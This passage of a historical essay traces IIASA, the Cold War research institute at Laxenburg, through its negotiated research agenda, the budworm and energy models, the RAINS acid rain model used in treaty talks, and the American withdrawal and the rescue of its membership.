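The Soviet negotiators hesitated to go beyond methodological research, which they thought less likely to cause political trouble than applied research. An applied study of a country's energy supply, for example, might conclude that the government is managing it badly. The Western negotiators thought an institute without applied research would not be worth having. According to McDonald, the two sides regularly said they agreed and then found that they still differed. They eventually settled on a balance of methodological and applied research, which he considers essential to the institute's founding.

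Raiffa had to turn this balance into a list of projects. He toured the members' capitals and noted what each member suggested, but no project had everyone's support, so he put together a portfolio with something for each member, including a group working purely on methods. For the applied projects he chose long-range problems, because people expected governments to interfere less with research on the distant future than with research on current policy. If a government interfered anyway, the researchers could switch to methodological work for a while. Each project ran at Laxenburg for a limited time, and Raiffa encouraged its researchers to plan how they would continue the work from their home institutes.

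The Eastern Europeans wanted more immediate help and hoped the institute would act partly as a consultant on their own countries' problems. Raiffa agreed to some of this work on condition that each job included research that advanced the field.

The Council had to approve the programme, but Raiffa recalled that its members could rarely agree on research in a formal meeting. They settled the main points privately beforehand. Rindzevičiūtė found that the institute's administrators knew this and scheduled long breaks in Council meetings to give members time to talk.

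### What the institute would not touch

In 1974 Raiffa tested how close to politics he could go. UN members were negotiating a treaty on the Law of the Sea, which was to settle, among other things, who could mine the deep seabed. Raiffa proposed a summer exercise in which scientists and others would meet informally and try out models of the issues. One possible subject was the economics of mining manganese nodules, lumps of metal ore on the ocean floor. The Council refused because it thought even this exercise was too political.

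McDonald contrasts this with the 1990s, when the Council's support for research on international negotiations about population and global warming was almost taken for granted. By then, the institute's acid rain model had been helping treaty negotiators for several years. In 1974 the institute was two years old and had no such record. A quarrel over the seabed could have seriously harmed it, and the exercise offered it little benefit.

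Global modelling was harder to refuse because some of the founders wanted it. In 1972, a few months before the founders signed the charter, a team led by Dennis Meadows published *The Limits to Growth*. It used a computer model of the world's population, industry, resources and pollution to argue that growth could not continue indefinitely. Aurelio Peccei had helped to found the Club of Rome, the private group that sponsored the work, and he hoped IIASA would do something similar. Zuckerman dismissed such forecasts as "hysterical computerized gloom". Gvishiani also criticized the book at first.

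Koopmans suggested holding conferences on global modelling, and Raiffa based a compromise on the idea. The institute would review other people's global models but not build its own. From 1974 it held a series of symposia where modellers from East and West presented their work and had to document it. The symposia gave modellers an international forum and let their critics question them and see how the models worked.

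The meetings were also discreet enough for politically awkward questions. At one in 1980, participants discussed what would happen if Poland and Hungary joined the European Economic Community. The modellers were fairly frank about their limits, acknowledging that nobody could verify many of their projections by experiment. *Groping in the Dark*, the institute's book on global modelling, praises the modellers for "being honest about how hard it is".

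Strategic subjects remained excluded even when scientists in both blocs wanted to study one of them, "nuclear winter". In 1983 American and Soviet teams announced that a nuclear war could fill the atmosphere with soot from burning cities, causing cold and darkness that would kill plants and animals far from the fighting. The Soviet calculations came from the Academy of Sciences' Computer Center in Moscow, where the mathematician Nikita Moiseev directed research. They assumed explosions totalling about 5,700 megatons and predicted that temperatures would drop by 15–40°C from Chad to Novosibirsk. Some modellers, such as the American Stephen Schneider, expected milder effects.

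IIASA had only an indirect part in this. Rindzevičiūtė, who has studied the project in detail, describes it as "not anchored in IIASA". The cooperation took place through a 1972 American–Soviet environmental agreement and an international scientific committee on the environment. In 1978 Vladimir Aleksandrov, from the Moscow centre, spent eight months in the United States, where he adapted an American climate model. Moiseev had helped to launch IIASA's water project, and his group presented a paper at one of the institute's global modelling conferences in 1981. He also tried, unsuccessfully, to set up a joint project to model the biosphere.

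The nuclear winter teams worked largely from public information, as IIASA's researchers did. The Soviet modellers had no official access to their own country's war plans, so they used a scenario published in the Swedish journal *Ambio*. During a satellite broadcast linking Washington and Moscow, the American astronomer Carl Sagan asked for Soviet data from nuclear tests, and the Soviet official Iurii Izrael evaded the question. Scientists from the two blocs could study a strategic subject together, but they did so through looser networks that had less to lose than an institute with a building, a staff and dues-paying members.

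### Levien's grid

When Levien took over in 1975, he reorganized the research in a pattern he knew from fourteen years at RAND. He created four research areas, each roughly matching a group of disciplines, and two large programs that cut across them, one on energy and one on food and agriculture. For example, a mathematician could belong to the methods area while working on the energy program.

Each program had a practical problem to solve, while the areas lasted longer and could recruit specialists who wanted colleagues in their own field. This grid of areas and programs also made the old compromise between East and West a permanent part of the institute's structure. Raiffa's methodology group became the System and Decision Sciences area, which, according to IIASA, both developed new methods and helped researchers elsewhere in the institute with theirs. The applied work therefore depended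 on methodological research, which was also a refuge from politics.

### The spruce budworm

One of the institute's first successes was a study of the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that feeds on fir and spruce in the forests of eastern North America. For decades it is so rare that people hardly notice it. Then its numbers explode within a few years, and it kills mature trees over huge areas. From the 1950s, foresters in eastern Canada sprayed insecticide to save the timber. This kept many trees alive but did not end the threat of an outbreak, so they had to keep spraying.

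Holling's team, which included Dantzig, Koopmans and Manne, built a computer model of how the pest spreads through Canadian forests. Ludwig, Jones and Holling later published a much simpler version of the problem. At its centre is an equation for how fast the number of budworm, B, changes over time:

dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − βB²/(α² + B²)

The part before the minus sign describes breeding. The population grows at a rate r when budworm are scarce, and more slowly as it approaches K, the largest number the foliage can feed. The part after the minus sign describes how many budworm birds eat. When budworm are rare, birds mostly hunt other prey. As budworm become common, birds eat many more of them, up to a limit, β, because each bird can eat only so much. When the budworm population is α, birds eat half of that limit.

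The trees change much more slowly than the insects. As a forest matures and its foliage thickens, K rises, and so does α, because birds have more branches to search. αr/β therefore rises as the forest ages. The table shows the budworm population levels, in multiples of α, at which breeding and losses balance, with K set at ten times α to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Forest | αr/β | Stable low level | Threshold | Stable outbreak level |
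|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.3 | 0.32 | none | none |
| Maturing | 0.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| Mature | 0.6 | none | none | 7.9 |

In the young forest, birds keep the budworm rare. In the maturing forest, they still can unless moths blow in from elsewhere and push the population above 2, in which case it climbs to 7.3. In the mature forest, the population has no stable low level, so an outbreak starts without any trigger. The insects then kill the trees, which lowers αr/β again. With these numbers, an outbreak becomes inevitable when αr/β passes about 0.56 and does not end until it falls below about 0.38, so reversing the small increase that started an outbreak will not stop it.

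This explains why foresters could find it hard to stop spraying. Insecticide reduces the number of budworm but preserves the mature foliage that makes an outbreak possible. If the spraying stops, the population rises again, and more of the forest is old enough to feed it. Holling concluded that managers who try to hold an ecosystem steady can make it more fragile. He argued for "adaptive" management, in which managers treat each policy as an experiment, watch what happens and change course when they are wrong.

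In 1984 the Canadian forest scientist T. Royama disputed the biology. He re-examined records from New Brunswick and argued that budworm numbers follow a slow, continuous cycle, driven mainly by parasites and other causes of death among the larvae. If he was right, the population does not jump between two stable levels. The case for adaptive management does not depend on whether he was right, because it assumes that managers will often be wrong about how an ecosystem works.

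McDonald lists the budworm study first among the research that won particular praise. The study also suited the institute politically because the forest was in North America, the data were open, and the Soviet government had no reason to care about the recommendations drawn from the model.

### Energy in a Finite World

The energy program was much larger and harder to keep out of politics. It began in 1973, the year of the first oil crisis, under Wolf Häfele. He had led West Germany's work on fast breeder reactors, which are nuclear reactors that produce more fuel than they consume. More than 140 scientists from 20 countries took part over seven years, at a cost of about $6.5 million. They published their results in 1981 in *Energy in a Finite World*.

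The team divided the world into seven regions, one of which was the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and prepared two scenarios to 2030, one with high economic growth and one with low. For each region, a first computer model turned assumptions about population, the economy and lifestyles into demand for energy. A second calculated the cheapest mix of sources to meet that demand, within limits on resources and on how fast each industry could build. A third estimated the economic effects. The analysts worked out trade between the regions by hand. According to the published description, they fed the results back through these steps until everything was consistent.

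In the study's scenarios, world energy use rose from about 8 terawatts in 1975 to about 22 in the low scenario and 36 in the high one, with fast breeder reactors providing a large part of the supply. One of the study's conclusions implied that the world would have to complete a nuclear power station every few days for fifty years. The team said the scenarios were not predictions, but it drew conclusions from them that it called "robust". Häfele presented them in speeches and in magazines such as *Scientific American*.

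Bill Keepin came to the institute in 1981 to study its energy models. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (1983), he compared the published results with simple projections he made directly from the team's input data, without running the models. The two were nearly identical. The models had therefore contributed very little to the results, which largely repeated assumptions that the team had not adequately supported.

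As a simplified example, suppose a region needs 100 units of energy, and the analysts decide that coal can supply at most 30, oil 25, gas 20 and nuclear power 25. The limits add up to exactly 100, so the computer's output looks like a calculation but can only repeat the numbers the analysts chose.

Keepin also found that small changes in uncertain data could produce very different results. He traced the breeder's large share to a 2 per cent cost advantage that the team had introduced 25 years into the future. The supply model minimised total cost, and models of this type tend to give all-or-nothing results. If electricity from a breeder costs 98 and electricity from its rival costs 100, the solution includes as many breeders as the limits allow, but if the breeder's cost rises to 101, it includes none. Nobody can forecast costs that precisely 25 years ahead. According to Keepin, the team's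 own early tests had revealed serious problems of this kind, but the final publications did not cite those tests.

He limited his criticism to the scenarios and took no position on nuclear power. He wrote that many of the scientists in the program had nothing to do with the scenarios, and that some strongly disagreed with the methods. He praised the program for gathering consistent data from every region of the world, and thought the contacts it created were perhaps its most important contribution.

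The institute published this attack on its largest project as one of its own working papers. Keepin's *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984) then set out the evidence at length in *Policy Sciences*. That year he and Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science who had worked on the problem with him at Laxenburg, also published the criticism in *Nature*, which had a much wider readership. Wynne explained the problem by arguing that analysts who try to be objective by separating technical questions from institutions and politics end up mixing their own informal judgements with the formal calculations, where readers cannot tell them apart.

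A rebuttal, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios?* (1984), appeared in the next issue of *Policy Sciences*. The study's defenders argued that Keepin had made a fundamental mistake by examining only the quantitative part of a much broader work. They also saw the dispute as a continuation of the old argument between "hard" energy paths, based on large power stations, and "soft" ones, based on saving energy and using renewable sources.

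The first point has some merit, because the book's surveys of resources and technologies did not depend on the scenarios. But the scenarios took up 300 of the technical volume's 850 pages and half of its executive summary, and the team based its most publicized conclusions on them. The second point may explain why people argued so fiercely, but it does not affect Keepin's comparison of inputs and outputs, which anyone could repeat whatever they thought of nuclear power.

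The criticism was still being discussed in 1992, when Schrattenholzer acknowledged in *The IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992*, a paper that the institute reissued, that people had often criticized the scenarios. He singled out the articles by Keepin and Wynne. McDonald's history refers to "controversial successes" in general but does not discuss the dispute. McDonald had written the study's executive summary, so he was not a neutral witness.

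The institute's rules on topics may have contributed to the problem. The energy program deliberately left out political, institutional and most social questions, which made it easier for scientists from both blocs to work together. But a decision to rely on breeder reactors is partly political. The researchers could not debate it as politics, so it entered the study as limits and costs. An institute that avoids political subjects may therefore still reach political conclusions, which readers will find harder to recognize.

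### How outsiders judged the work

Raiffa did not try to control what his researchers produced. He thought such control would achieve little and could damage morale, and that the best way to get good research was to choose good people. He therefore left much of the checking to outsiders.

The most thorough reviews came from the National Science Foundation, which paid the American share. McDonald reports that it commissioned them in 1976 and 1979, and the documents he lists date from August 1978 to October 1980. The reviewers visited Laxenburg, assessed publications and surveyed Americans who had worked there or attended conferences. Separate reports covered new mathematical methods, other methods, the use of the results in policy, international collaboration and how well the institute spread its findings in the United States.

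According to McDonald, every review praised some projects and identified others that the institute should strengthen or end, and each time the institute received further support. He does not say which projects the reviewers faulted. The reviewers were also fairly close to the institute. Carl Kaysen, who wrote one of the 1980 reports, had gone to Moscow with Bundy in 1967 to help negotiate the institute's founding. Others, such as Abraham Charnes and C. West Churchman, were leading figures in operations research and systems thinking, so they were well qualified to judge the techniques but less likely than a sceptic such as Ida Hoos to question whether the whole approach worked.

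In 1981 the foundation decided to stop funding the institute and gave poor research quality as one of its reasons. Congress disagreed. The foundation's division for international programs needed savings because its proposed budget had just been halved, so its judgment of the research that year is weaker evidence than the reviews it had commissioned when it wasn't looking for cuts.

The Royal Society's criticism was more consistent. It complained about the shortage of articles in specialist journals and cited a "lack of intellectual merit" in the research plan when it gave up the British membership in 1982. It later withdrew that second charge but did not rejoin. The energy dispute partly supports the complaint about journals, since the energy team had published its full analysis in a book and the detailed criticism appeared in journals afterwards. But publishing in journals was not a complete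 safeguard. *Science* had published an article by Häfele on the study, and finding the flaws still took someone with access to the models two years.

Other organizations had a higher opinion of the institute. In its early years, the heads of the World Health Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme worried about the quality of research in the politicized UN system and were interested in giving IIASA some of their work. McDonald also credits the institute with setting the standard in the mid-1980s for estimating how global warming would affect world agriculture. He claims that its early work influenced essentially every international science program on natural resources and the environment over the following two decades. This is a staff member's judgement and would be very hard to test.

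In 1993 the Council introduced regular outside checks. It appointed three external committees, each responsible for checking a third of the research, and one committee visited Laxenburg each year.

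## The acid rain model and its use in treaty negotiations

The IIASA project with the best-documented influence on governments was a computer model of acid rain called RAINS, short for Regional Acidification Information and Simulation. The team started work in 1983. By September 1984 it was showing the model to officials negotiating a treaty, the kind of involvement the Council had refused ten years earlier.

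### Why the blocs had to negotiate about sulphur

Coal and oil contain sulphur, which becomes sulphur dioxide when they burn. The gas turns to acid in the clouds and comes down in rain, snow and dust, which can kill fish and trees and corrode stone. Tall chimneys spared the towns around a power station but released the gas higher up, where the wind carried it further. By 1967, when the Swedish scientist Svante Odén warned governments about the problem, sulphur from Britain, the Ruhr and Poland was damaging forests and lakes in Sweden.

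Acid rain often did the most damage in countries that were not the largest polluters. As Hordijk and Amann (2007) explain in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*, Europe's prevailing wind carries pollution towards the north-east, and northern Europe is more sensitive to acid than the south. Soils formed from granite, unlike those formed from limestone, do not neutralize acid.

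The early dispute therefore set polluters against victims more than East against West. In 1978 Gro Harlem Brundtland, later Norway's prime minister, visited Moscow. The two sides agreed that Norway would persuade the Nordic countries to support an international agreement and the Soviet Union would bring in Eastern Europe. Britain, France and West Germany attacked the proposal at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, a Geneva body to which both blocs belonged. Rindzevičiūtė thinks the Soviets wanted to look progressive abroad, but they also had a direct interest, since a Soviet institute had estimated that acid rain did $150 million of damage a year in the European part of the country.

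In November 1979, 33 countries signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution. They promised to limit air pollution, to reduce it gradually as far as possible and to exchange information about it. The convention left the size of the cuts to later protocols. In the first sulphur protocol, signed in Helsinki in July 1985, 21 countries agreed to cut sulphur by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. Each could apply the cut either to its total emissions or only to the sulphur that crossed its borders.

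### How the model worked

RAINS first calculated the sulphur emitted by burning fuel in each of 27 countries. It multiplied the amount of fuel burned by its sulphur content, then subtracted the sulphur that stayed in the ash or that cleaning equipment removed. For example, a million tonnes of coal with a sulphur content of 2 per cent contains 20,000 tonnes of sulphur. If 5 per cent of that sulphur stays in the ash, a plant without cleaning equipment emits the other 19,000 tonnes. The energy figures came from international statistics and, for future years, from governments' forecasts.

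The next step was the wind. A Norwegian model, developed at a centre in Oslo that worked for the convention, calculated how much of each country's sulphur came down in each square of a map of Europe. The squares measured 150 kilometres on each side. RAINS stored these shares in a table and used them to add up the sulphur reaching each place:

Dⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢⱼEᵢ + bⱼ

Here Eᵢ is country i's sulphur emissions, tᵢⱼ is the share of them that lands in place j, and bⱼ is background sulphur that nobody can trace to a particular country. Dⱼ is the total deposition in place j.

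The model then compared deposition with what soils and lakes could withstand. Soil can turn acid because it runs out of the substances that neutralize acid, or because acid arrives faster than they can neutralize it. Negotiators later used a simpler measure, the "critical load", the most acid an ecosystem can receive each year without long-term damage. Alcamo, Shaw and Hordijk (1991), in *Science and Strategies in Europe*, give expert recommendations of about 0.2 to 2 grams of sulphur per square metre, depending on the ecosystem, and take 1 gram as representative. They estimate that 62 per cent of Europe's land received more than that in 1980, and that the worst places received over 10 grams.

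Finally, the model estimated what cuts would cost. The modellers listed the ways each country could remove sulphur, such as buying cleaner fuel, injecting limestone into furnaces or washing the gas out of the smoke, and ranked them by cost. Costs rose steeply as a country used up its cheap options. Across Europe, removing as much sulphur as the technology allowed would cost 4.7 times as much as a 30 per cent cut in every country, but remove only 2.1 times as much.

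### Finding the cheapest plan

Users could run the model forwards, by choosing a policy and looking at its effects, or backwards, by setting environmental goals and asking for the cheapest way to meet them. Batterman, Amann and colleagues (1986) described the second method in *Optimal Sulfur Dioxide Abatement Policies in Europe*, a paper they wrote at the request of the convention's secretariat. The computer looks for the national emissions that minimize the total cost of cuts while keeping deposition at every place within its limit:

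minimize Σᵢ Cᵢ(Eᵢ)

subject to Σᵢ tᵢⱼEᵢ + bⱼ ≤ Lⱼ for every place j

Cᵢ(Eᵢ) is the cost to country i of reducing its emissions to Eᵢ, and Lⱼ is the limit at place j. No country can cut its emissions further than its technology allows. This is a problem in linear programming, Dantzig's field.

An invented example shows why the cheapest plan usually requires unequal cuts. Countries A and B each emit 100,000 tonnes of sulphur a year. A group of lakes receives 40 per cent of A's sulphur and 20 per cent of B's, a total of 60,000 tonnes, but can tolerate only 42,000. A can remove its first 40,000 tonnes for $500 a tonne, but each further tonne costs $3,000. Removing sulphur in B costs $1,000 a tonne.

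| Plan | A's cut | B's cut | Sulphur reaching the lakes | A pays | B pays | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 30% | 30% | 42,000 tonnes | $15 million | $30 million | $45 million |
| Cheapest plan | 40% | 10% | 42,000 tonnes | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million |

Keeping a tonne out of the lakes costs $1,250 with A's cheap measures, because 40 per cent of what A removes would have landed there. It costs $5,000 in B and $7,500 with A's expensive measures. The cheapest plan therefore uses all of A's cheap measures and makes the remaining cuts in B. This plan costs $15 million less in total than equal cuts. A pays $5 million more and B pays $20 million less, so B could compensate A and still save money.

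The savings could also be large across Europe as a whole. Alcamo and his co-editors estimated that halting the acidification of Central Europe's forest soils would cost 52 billion Deutschmarks a year if every country cut emissions by 70 per cent. The cheapest plan to achieve the same result would cost 15.4 billion a year and reduce Europe's total emissions by only 23 per cent.

The saving depended heavily on the goal, however. An equal 50 per cent cut would have reduced deposition in the worst-hit places to about 9 grams. Batterman and colleagues found that the cheapest plan could achieve this for 57 per cent of the cost. When they required every place in Europe to be at least as clean as under equal cuts, the saving fell below 1 per cent. Much of the saving in the first case came from leaving some places dirtier than equal cuts would have.

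### Secret emissions

A power station near a border sends more sulphur abroad than one far inland, so the modellers wanted emissions for each square of the map. The Soviet government refused to supply them. Its chief negotiator, Valentin Sokolovskii, explained that the figures could reveal where heavy industry was located, which would be strategically important in a war. The Soviets at first submitted only a national total, but later agreed to provide some data on the sulphur crossing their western border. Their neighbours could then estimate how much Soviet sulphur was reaching them without learning where the factories were.

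Rindzevičiūtė notes that Soviet scientists found it easier to work with Westerners on nuclear winter than on acid rain, because acid rain research required data on real emissions, whereas nuclear winter could be studied with hypothetical explosions. Even wood samples could be sensitive, because tree rings record local pollution and radioactivity and might help someone find a missile silo.

The convention had two data-processing centres, one in Oslo and one in Moscow. Through the Moscow centre, the Soviets could take part while controlling what they disclosed. Leen Hordijk, the Dutch economist who took over the acid rain project in 1984, could write directly to Western scientists. But to get data from Moscow, he needed IIASA's director to approach Iurii Izrael, who ran the Soviet weather and environmental monitoring service.

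The modellers checked the emissions figures that countries reported. If a figure looked wrong for the size of a country's industry, they calculated a more plausible one and took it to the country's officials. They did this with Italy as well as Poland and Romania. One participant told Rindzevičiūtė that they usually found flawed methods, not falsification. In some cases, though, the modellers thought it polite not to look too closely at methods that had produced conveniently low numbers.

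### From a lunch break to the 1994 protocol

Before the model existed, Eliodoro Runca, the Italian scientist who started the project, toured European capitals to win support for it. On September 26, 1984, Hordijk's team presented the model to about 25 officials during a lunch break in the Geneva talks. IIASA had no formal relationship with the UN, so for several months the modellers had to stay in a lounge next to the negotiating room. The Soviet negotiators were sceptical at first, but their support helped get the team admitted.

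Hordijk recalled that the chief Soviet, Canadian and Dutch negotiators quickly became convinced that only the model could produce an agreement. However, *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* acknowledges that negotiators concluded the 1985 protocol without a model. They did not need one because the protocol set the same percentage cut for every country.

For the next sulphur protocol, the negotiators planned to have every country cut its emissions by 60 per cent. By Hordijk and Amann's account, sample calculations gradually persuaded them that unequal cuts would protect more of the environment for much less money. Unequal cuts were politically difficult because they look less fair and can put a country's industry at a disadvantage. In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA to analyse a range of scenarios. In one of them, the share of ecosystems receiving more sulphur than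 their critical load fell from 30 per cent in 1990 to 7 per cent. With minor changes, this scenario became the basis of the protocol that governments signed in Oslo in June 1994. Hordijk and Amann estimated that it saved several billion euros a year compared with the original plan.

American and British officials had wanted a cost-benefit analysis instead, which would compare the cost of emission cuts with the monetary value of the damage avoided. The Soviets objected to this method because it rested on market principles. Hordijk also distrusted it, because he had seen policymakers pick a single number from a wide range of uncertainty, and he later removed it from the model.

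Later in the 1980s, Swedish scientists developed the concept of critical loads, which are estimates of how much acid a lake can tolerate. The model calculated the cheapest way to stay below that limit, so capitalist and communist governments could use the result without agreeing on what the lake was worth.

### Why opponents could trust it

Hordijk and Amann attribute much of the trust in RAINS to the people who built it. The team came from many countries, and scientific organizations in both blocs paid for the institute. Purely Swedish or Russian research would have met with suspicion. Some British scientists were already denying that Britain contributed to the damage in Scandinavia, and governments called one another's national studies biased.

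The energy study had shown that an international staff was not enough by itself. RAINS was also easier for outsiders to test. Its technical description was free, and *Acidification in Europe*, by Alcamo, Amann and colleagues, describes a version that ran on a personal computer. Officials who doubted a forecast of energy use could enter their own and see how the results changed. East Germany used parts of RAINS in its national model.

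The modellers also relied on material governments had already accepted, including the convention's own wind model and official energy forecasts, so a government that disliked the results would sometimes have had to dispute its own figures. The team consulted future users while building the model, tried to keep it simple and promised not to recommend policies. Good timing also helped. *Integrated assessment models as a basis for air pollution negotiations* contrasts Europe with the United States, where new legislation passed before the scientific assessment was finished.

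Most of this explanation comes from the modellers or from people who worked with them. The Soviet case is also a fairly easy test of trust, because the Soviets had supported an agreement on acid rain since 1978 and the model did not require them to accept anything they opposed.

### Disputed data, values and credit

The cost estimates were weaker than the precise results suggest. The 1986 version used West German prices for every country and assumed that all industrial boilers were the same size. These simplifications could change which countries had to cut emissions. When Batterman and colleagues set a target for southern Finland, the cheapest plan and the plan that removed the least sulphur gave several countries very different cuts. The model also left out the cost of saving energy, although Alcamo and his co-editors estimated that greater efficiency and renewable energy could reduce emissions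 by 60 per cent. The size of the map squares also mattered. Oxley et al., in *Spatialities & temporalities of metrics in integrated assessment models*, warn that models of this kind can give very different results at a different resolution.

Using the model required value judgements that better data would not have removed. Batterman and colleagues acknowledged that the choice of goal could decide the outcome, since protecting lakes would mainly affect northern Europe and protecting forests would mainly affect central Europe. Adding up costs across Europe counts a mark spent by Poland the same as one spent by West Germany, even though Poland was poorer. The 1994 protocol also allowed some ecosystems to keep receiving too much acid. Officials and scientists made these choices together. According to Rindzevičiūtė, the modellers did not work with environmental activists.

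IIASA's *The RAINS Model* says that governments could not have negotiated their next agreement, the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, which covered four pollutants at once, without a model like RAINS. This is plausible, given how complicated the treaty was, but it can't be tested. Negotiators also used other models, and Gonzalez (2001), in *Transboundary Air Pollution*, lists two of them, ASAM and CASM, among the main ones.

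It is even harder to credit the model with cleaner air. Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions fell by more than 60 per cent in about twenty years, but in their own chart Hordijk and Amann attribute part of the reduction to changes in the energy supply. Much of Eastern Europe's heavy industry also closed after 1989.

The political scientist Robert Darst doubts that the cooperation changed Soviet behaviour at all. In his view, Moscow joined the convention for foreign policy reasons and only "projected cooperativeness", with no effect on its environmental policy at home. Rindzevičiūtė replies that he looked at the treaty and ignored the work behind it, which created lasting contacts between scientists and helped make environmental safety a higher Soviet priority. Her evidence for the contacts is strong, but the change in priorities also had other causes, including a series of environmental disasters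 in the Soviet Union.

The best-supported claim is that RAINS changed the form of the agreement, from equal cuts to cuts based on where sulphur did harm and how much it cost to remove. Scientists from both blocs built the model during the Cold War, but the first treaty to rely on it came more than two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

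## How the institute survived the American withdrawal and later crises

### The White House withdraws

When Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, American policy towards the Soviet Union turned from bridge-building to isolation and pressure. The change first affected IIASA through Reagan's proposed budget for fiscal year 1982, which halved the money for the National Science Foundation's Division of International Programs. With the support of the foundation's director, John Slaughter, the division chose to stop funding IIASA. According to McDonald, the division said that it had better uses for the money, particularly exchanges with single countries, that the Soviets did not reciprocate, and that the research was poor.

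Philip Handler, who had negotiated the charter and was still president of the National Academy of Sciences, protested to Slaughter, the budget director, David Stockman, and the secretary of state, Alexander Haig. Several Western European governments asked the administration to reconsider, and several hundred American scientists wrote to Slaughter and to members of Congress. Congress restored the funding for 1982. The administration cut it again in its proposal for 1983 and added national security to its reasons.

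Congress felt able to judge the research, the exchange with the Soviets and the competing uses for the money, and it again disagreed with the administration on all of these. But it deferred to the president on the new reason, national security, which was the argument outsiders could check least. It did so even though the House committee doubted that anyone had fully evaluated the evidence.

In March 1982 Frank Press, Handler's successor, told the White House that the academy had reviewed the classified documents and believed it should stay in IIASA. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, replied on March 20 that the government was completely withdrawing its support. He wrote that other programs served American science better, and he repeated the complaints about reciprocity and "Soviet abuse of the Institute". He also thought it "particularly inappropriate" to remain while Washington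 was showing its displeasure at the Soviet role in the martial law that Poland's communist government had declared in December 1981. He suggested that the academy give notice soon.

Martial law in Poland cannot explain the original decision, because the foundation had dropped IIASA months earlier. The administration's first proposal did not cite security either. Poland and security may explain why the White House refused to change its mind, but Congress twice examined and rejected the original reasons for cutting the money.

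The membership belonged to the academy, not the government, so Keyworth could only suggest that the academy leave. The academy agreed against its own judgement and notified IIASA that it would leave at the end of the year. In a resolution, the academy's council also expressed hope that American scientists could continue to take part.

### A second academy takes the seat

IIASA's American supporters had started to organize before Keyworth wrote. In December 1981 they formed an independent planning group under Charles Maechling, the lawyer who had worked on the charter, with Chester Cooper of Oak Ridge Associated Universities as its executive director. Both of IIASA's former directors, Raiffa and Levien, joined, as did T. Keith Glennan, who had helped Levien raise money from companies, and the staff director of the House subcommittee responsible for science.

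At first the group tried to get the government's decision reversed. After Keyworth's letter, it looked for another body to hold the American membership and for private money to pay the dues. The administration and the National Academy both promised to stay neutral.

Raiffa, who taught at Harvard, approached the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society also based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its outgoing and incoming presidents and several council members were interested. Its executive officer attended the planning group's meeting in June, and its council voted over the summer to take on the membership. The councils of the two American academies and of IIASA then passed parallel resolutions, and the transfer took effect on January 1, 1983, without any government having to sign an agreement.

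IIASA's Council made this easier by being patient. It had indicated in November 1981 that it would be flexible, and in April 1982 it held an emergency session to reaffirm its support for the institute. In June it let Maechling and Cooper present their plans, though neither represented a member. Bruce Hannay of the National Academy still held the American seat at that meeting and was generally supportive. While in Vienna, Maechling briefed the Austrian chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, whose government had provided the palace.

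For 1983 the American Academy raised $1.15 million, 57 per cent of its assessed dues, from large private foundations and from companies already giving through Levien's program. The academy agreed that IIASA should bill it for the full amount, and each year it told the Council the smaller amount it realistically hoped to raise. The United States therefore kept a superpower's formal obligations, while the Council tolerated the shortfall. If dues still followed the ratio Levien described, the Americans owed a little over a fifth of the institute's total dues, and the private money reduced the loss to about a tenth of that total.

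### Britain leaves and the Soviet Union nearly follows

This rescue was unusual, and a similar attempt in Britain failed. The Royal Society resigned by telegram in May 1982, citing the American government's withdrawal as well as its own criticism of the research plan. Another British body, the Fellowship of Engineering, agreed to take over the membership if it could find the money, but it could not, and British membership ended. In both countries a second learned society was willing to serve, but only the United States had wealthy private foundations interested in this kind of work. McDonald considers those foundations critical and writes that no other member has survived a complete loss of government money in this way.

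French support also began a long, uneven decline. The support continued for several years after the crisis, but in 1993, after the American government had returned, the Council voted unanimously to end French membership.

The Soviet Union probably came closer to leaving than anyone outside Moscow knew. Kosygin, who had protected the project since 1967, died in 1980. Officials who disliked IIASA now had a strong argument, since the Soviet Union would be paying in full for an institute the American government refused to fund. In 1982 the Soviet leadership decided to withdraw.

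Jermen Gvishiani, still chairman of IIASA's Council, gathered Communist Party secretaries to lobby his new superior, Guri Marchuk, head of the State Committee for Science and Technology. Marchuk hesitated, but they persuaded him. He then convinced Yuri Andropov. McDonald describes Andropov as head of the KGB at the time, and Andropov became leader of the Soviet Union that November.

McDonald cites no document for this story. He had interviewed Gvishiani and his assistant Bykov, so it may well come from Gvishiani himself, whom it flatters. The payments are at least consistent with it. In 1983 the Soviet member paid $1.92 million, the same as the year before, instead of cutting its contribution to match the American one. If both superpowers had left, the institute would have lost nearly half its dues and its reason for existing.

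McDonald does not say why Andropov agreed to support IIASA. Americans who believed that the KGB was exploiting the institute would have found his support suspicious, but he was about to lead the Soviet Union and had other reasons to avoid a public break with a dozen Western academies.

The Council raised the dues by about 5 or 6 per cent a year from 1983 to 1986 to cover Austrian inflation, but the Soviet member never paid the increases. By 1986 it was paying roughly four-fifths of its full bill of about $2.35 million.

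### Grants that took more than a year to approve

In early 1984 the American Academy formally asked the government to resume its support. George Shultz, who had replaced Haig, addressed his reply to McGeorge Bundy that September. He agreed to let the government pay for individual projects at IIASA if officials first checked each one against American policy on science and national security.

The academy then asked its supporters in Congress to put money for these projects into the National Science Foundation's budget for 1986. In October 1985 it submitted a long proposal for six projects costing $500,000. The intelligence committee COMEX raised its objections, and after seventeen months the National Security Council rejected the proposal. Later proposals succeeded, but each took fourteen or fifteen months because officials reviewed it for security after the foundation's usual scientific review.

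The foundation's summary of one grant, reproduced on the website Grantome, lists six projects costing a total of $455,000. They included population ageing and methods of optimization, two of the subjects that COMEX had examined in 1986. The State Department cleared the projects on March 15, 1988, a year after the National Security Council had turned down the earlier proposal. The reviews therefore delayed work on these subjects but did not prevent it. Officials may have become less strict as relations with Moscow improved, or the new proposals may have met some of their objections.

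The foundation's support rose to $550,000 in fiscal year 1988 and $845,000 in 1989. This was still far less than full dues, and it came with conditions that no other member could impose. The Americans chose their projects, and the director could not know more than a year ahead which ones would be approved. Other members were envious and said they would also like to pay less and choose their projects.

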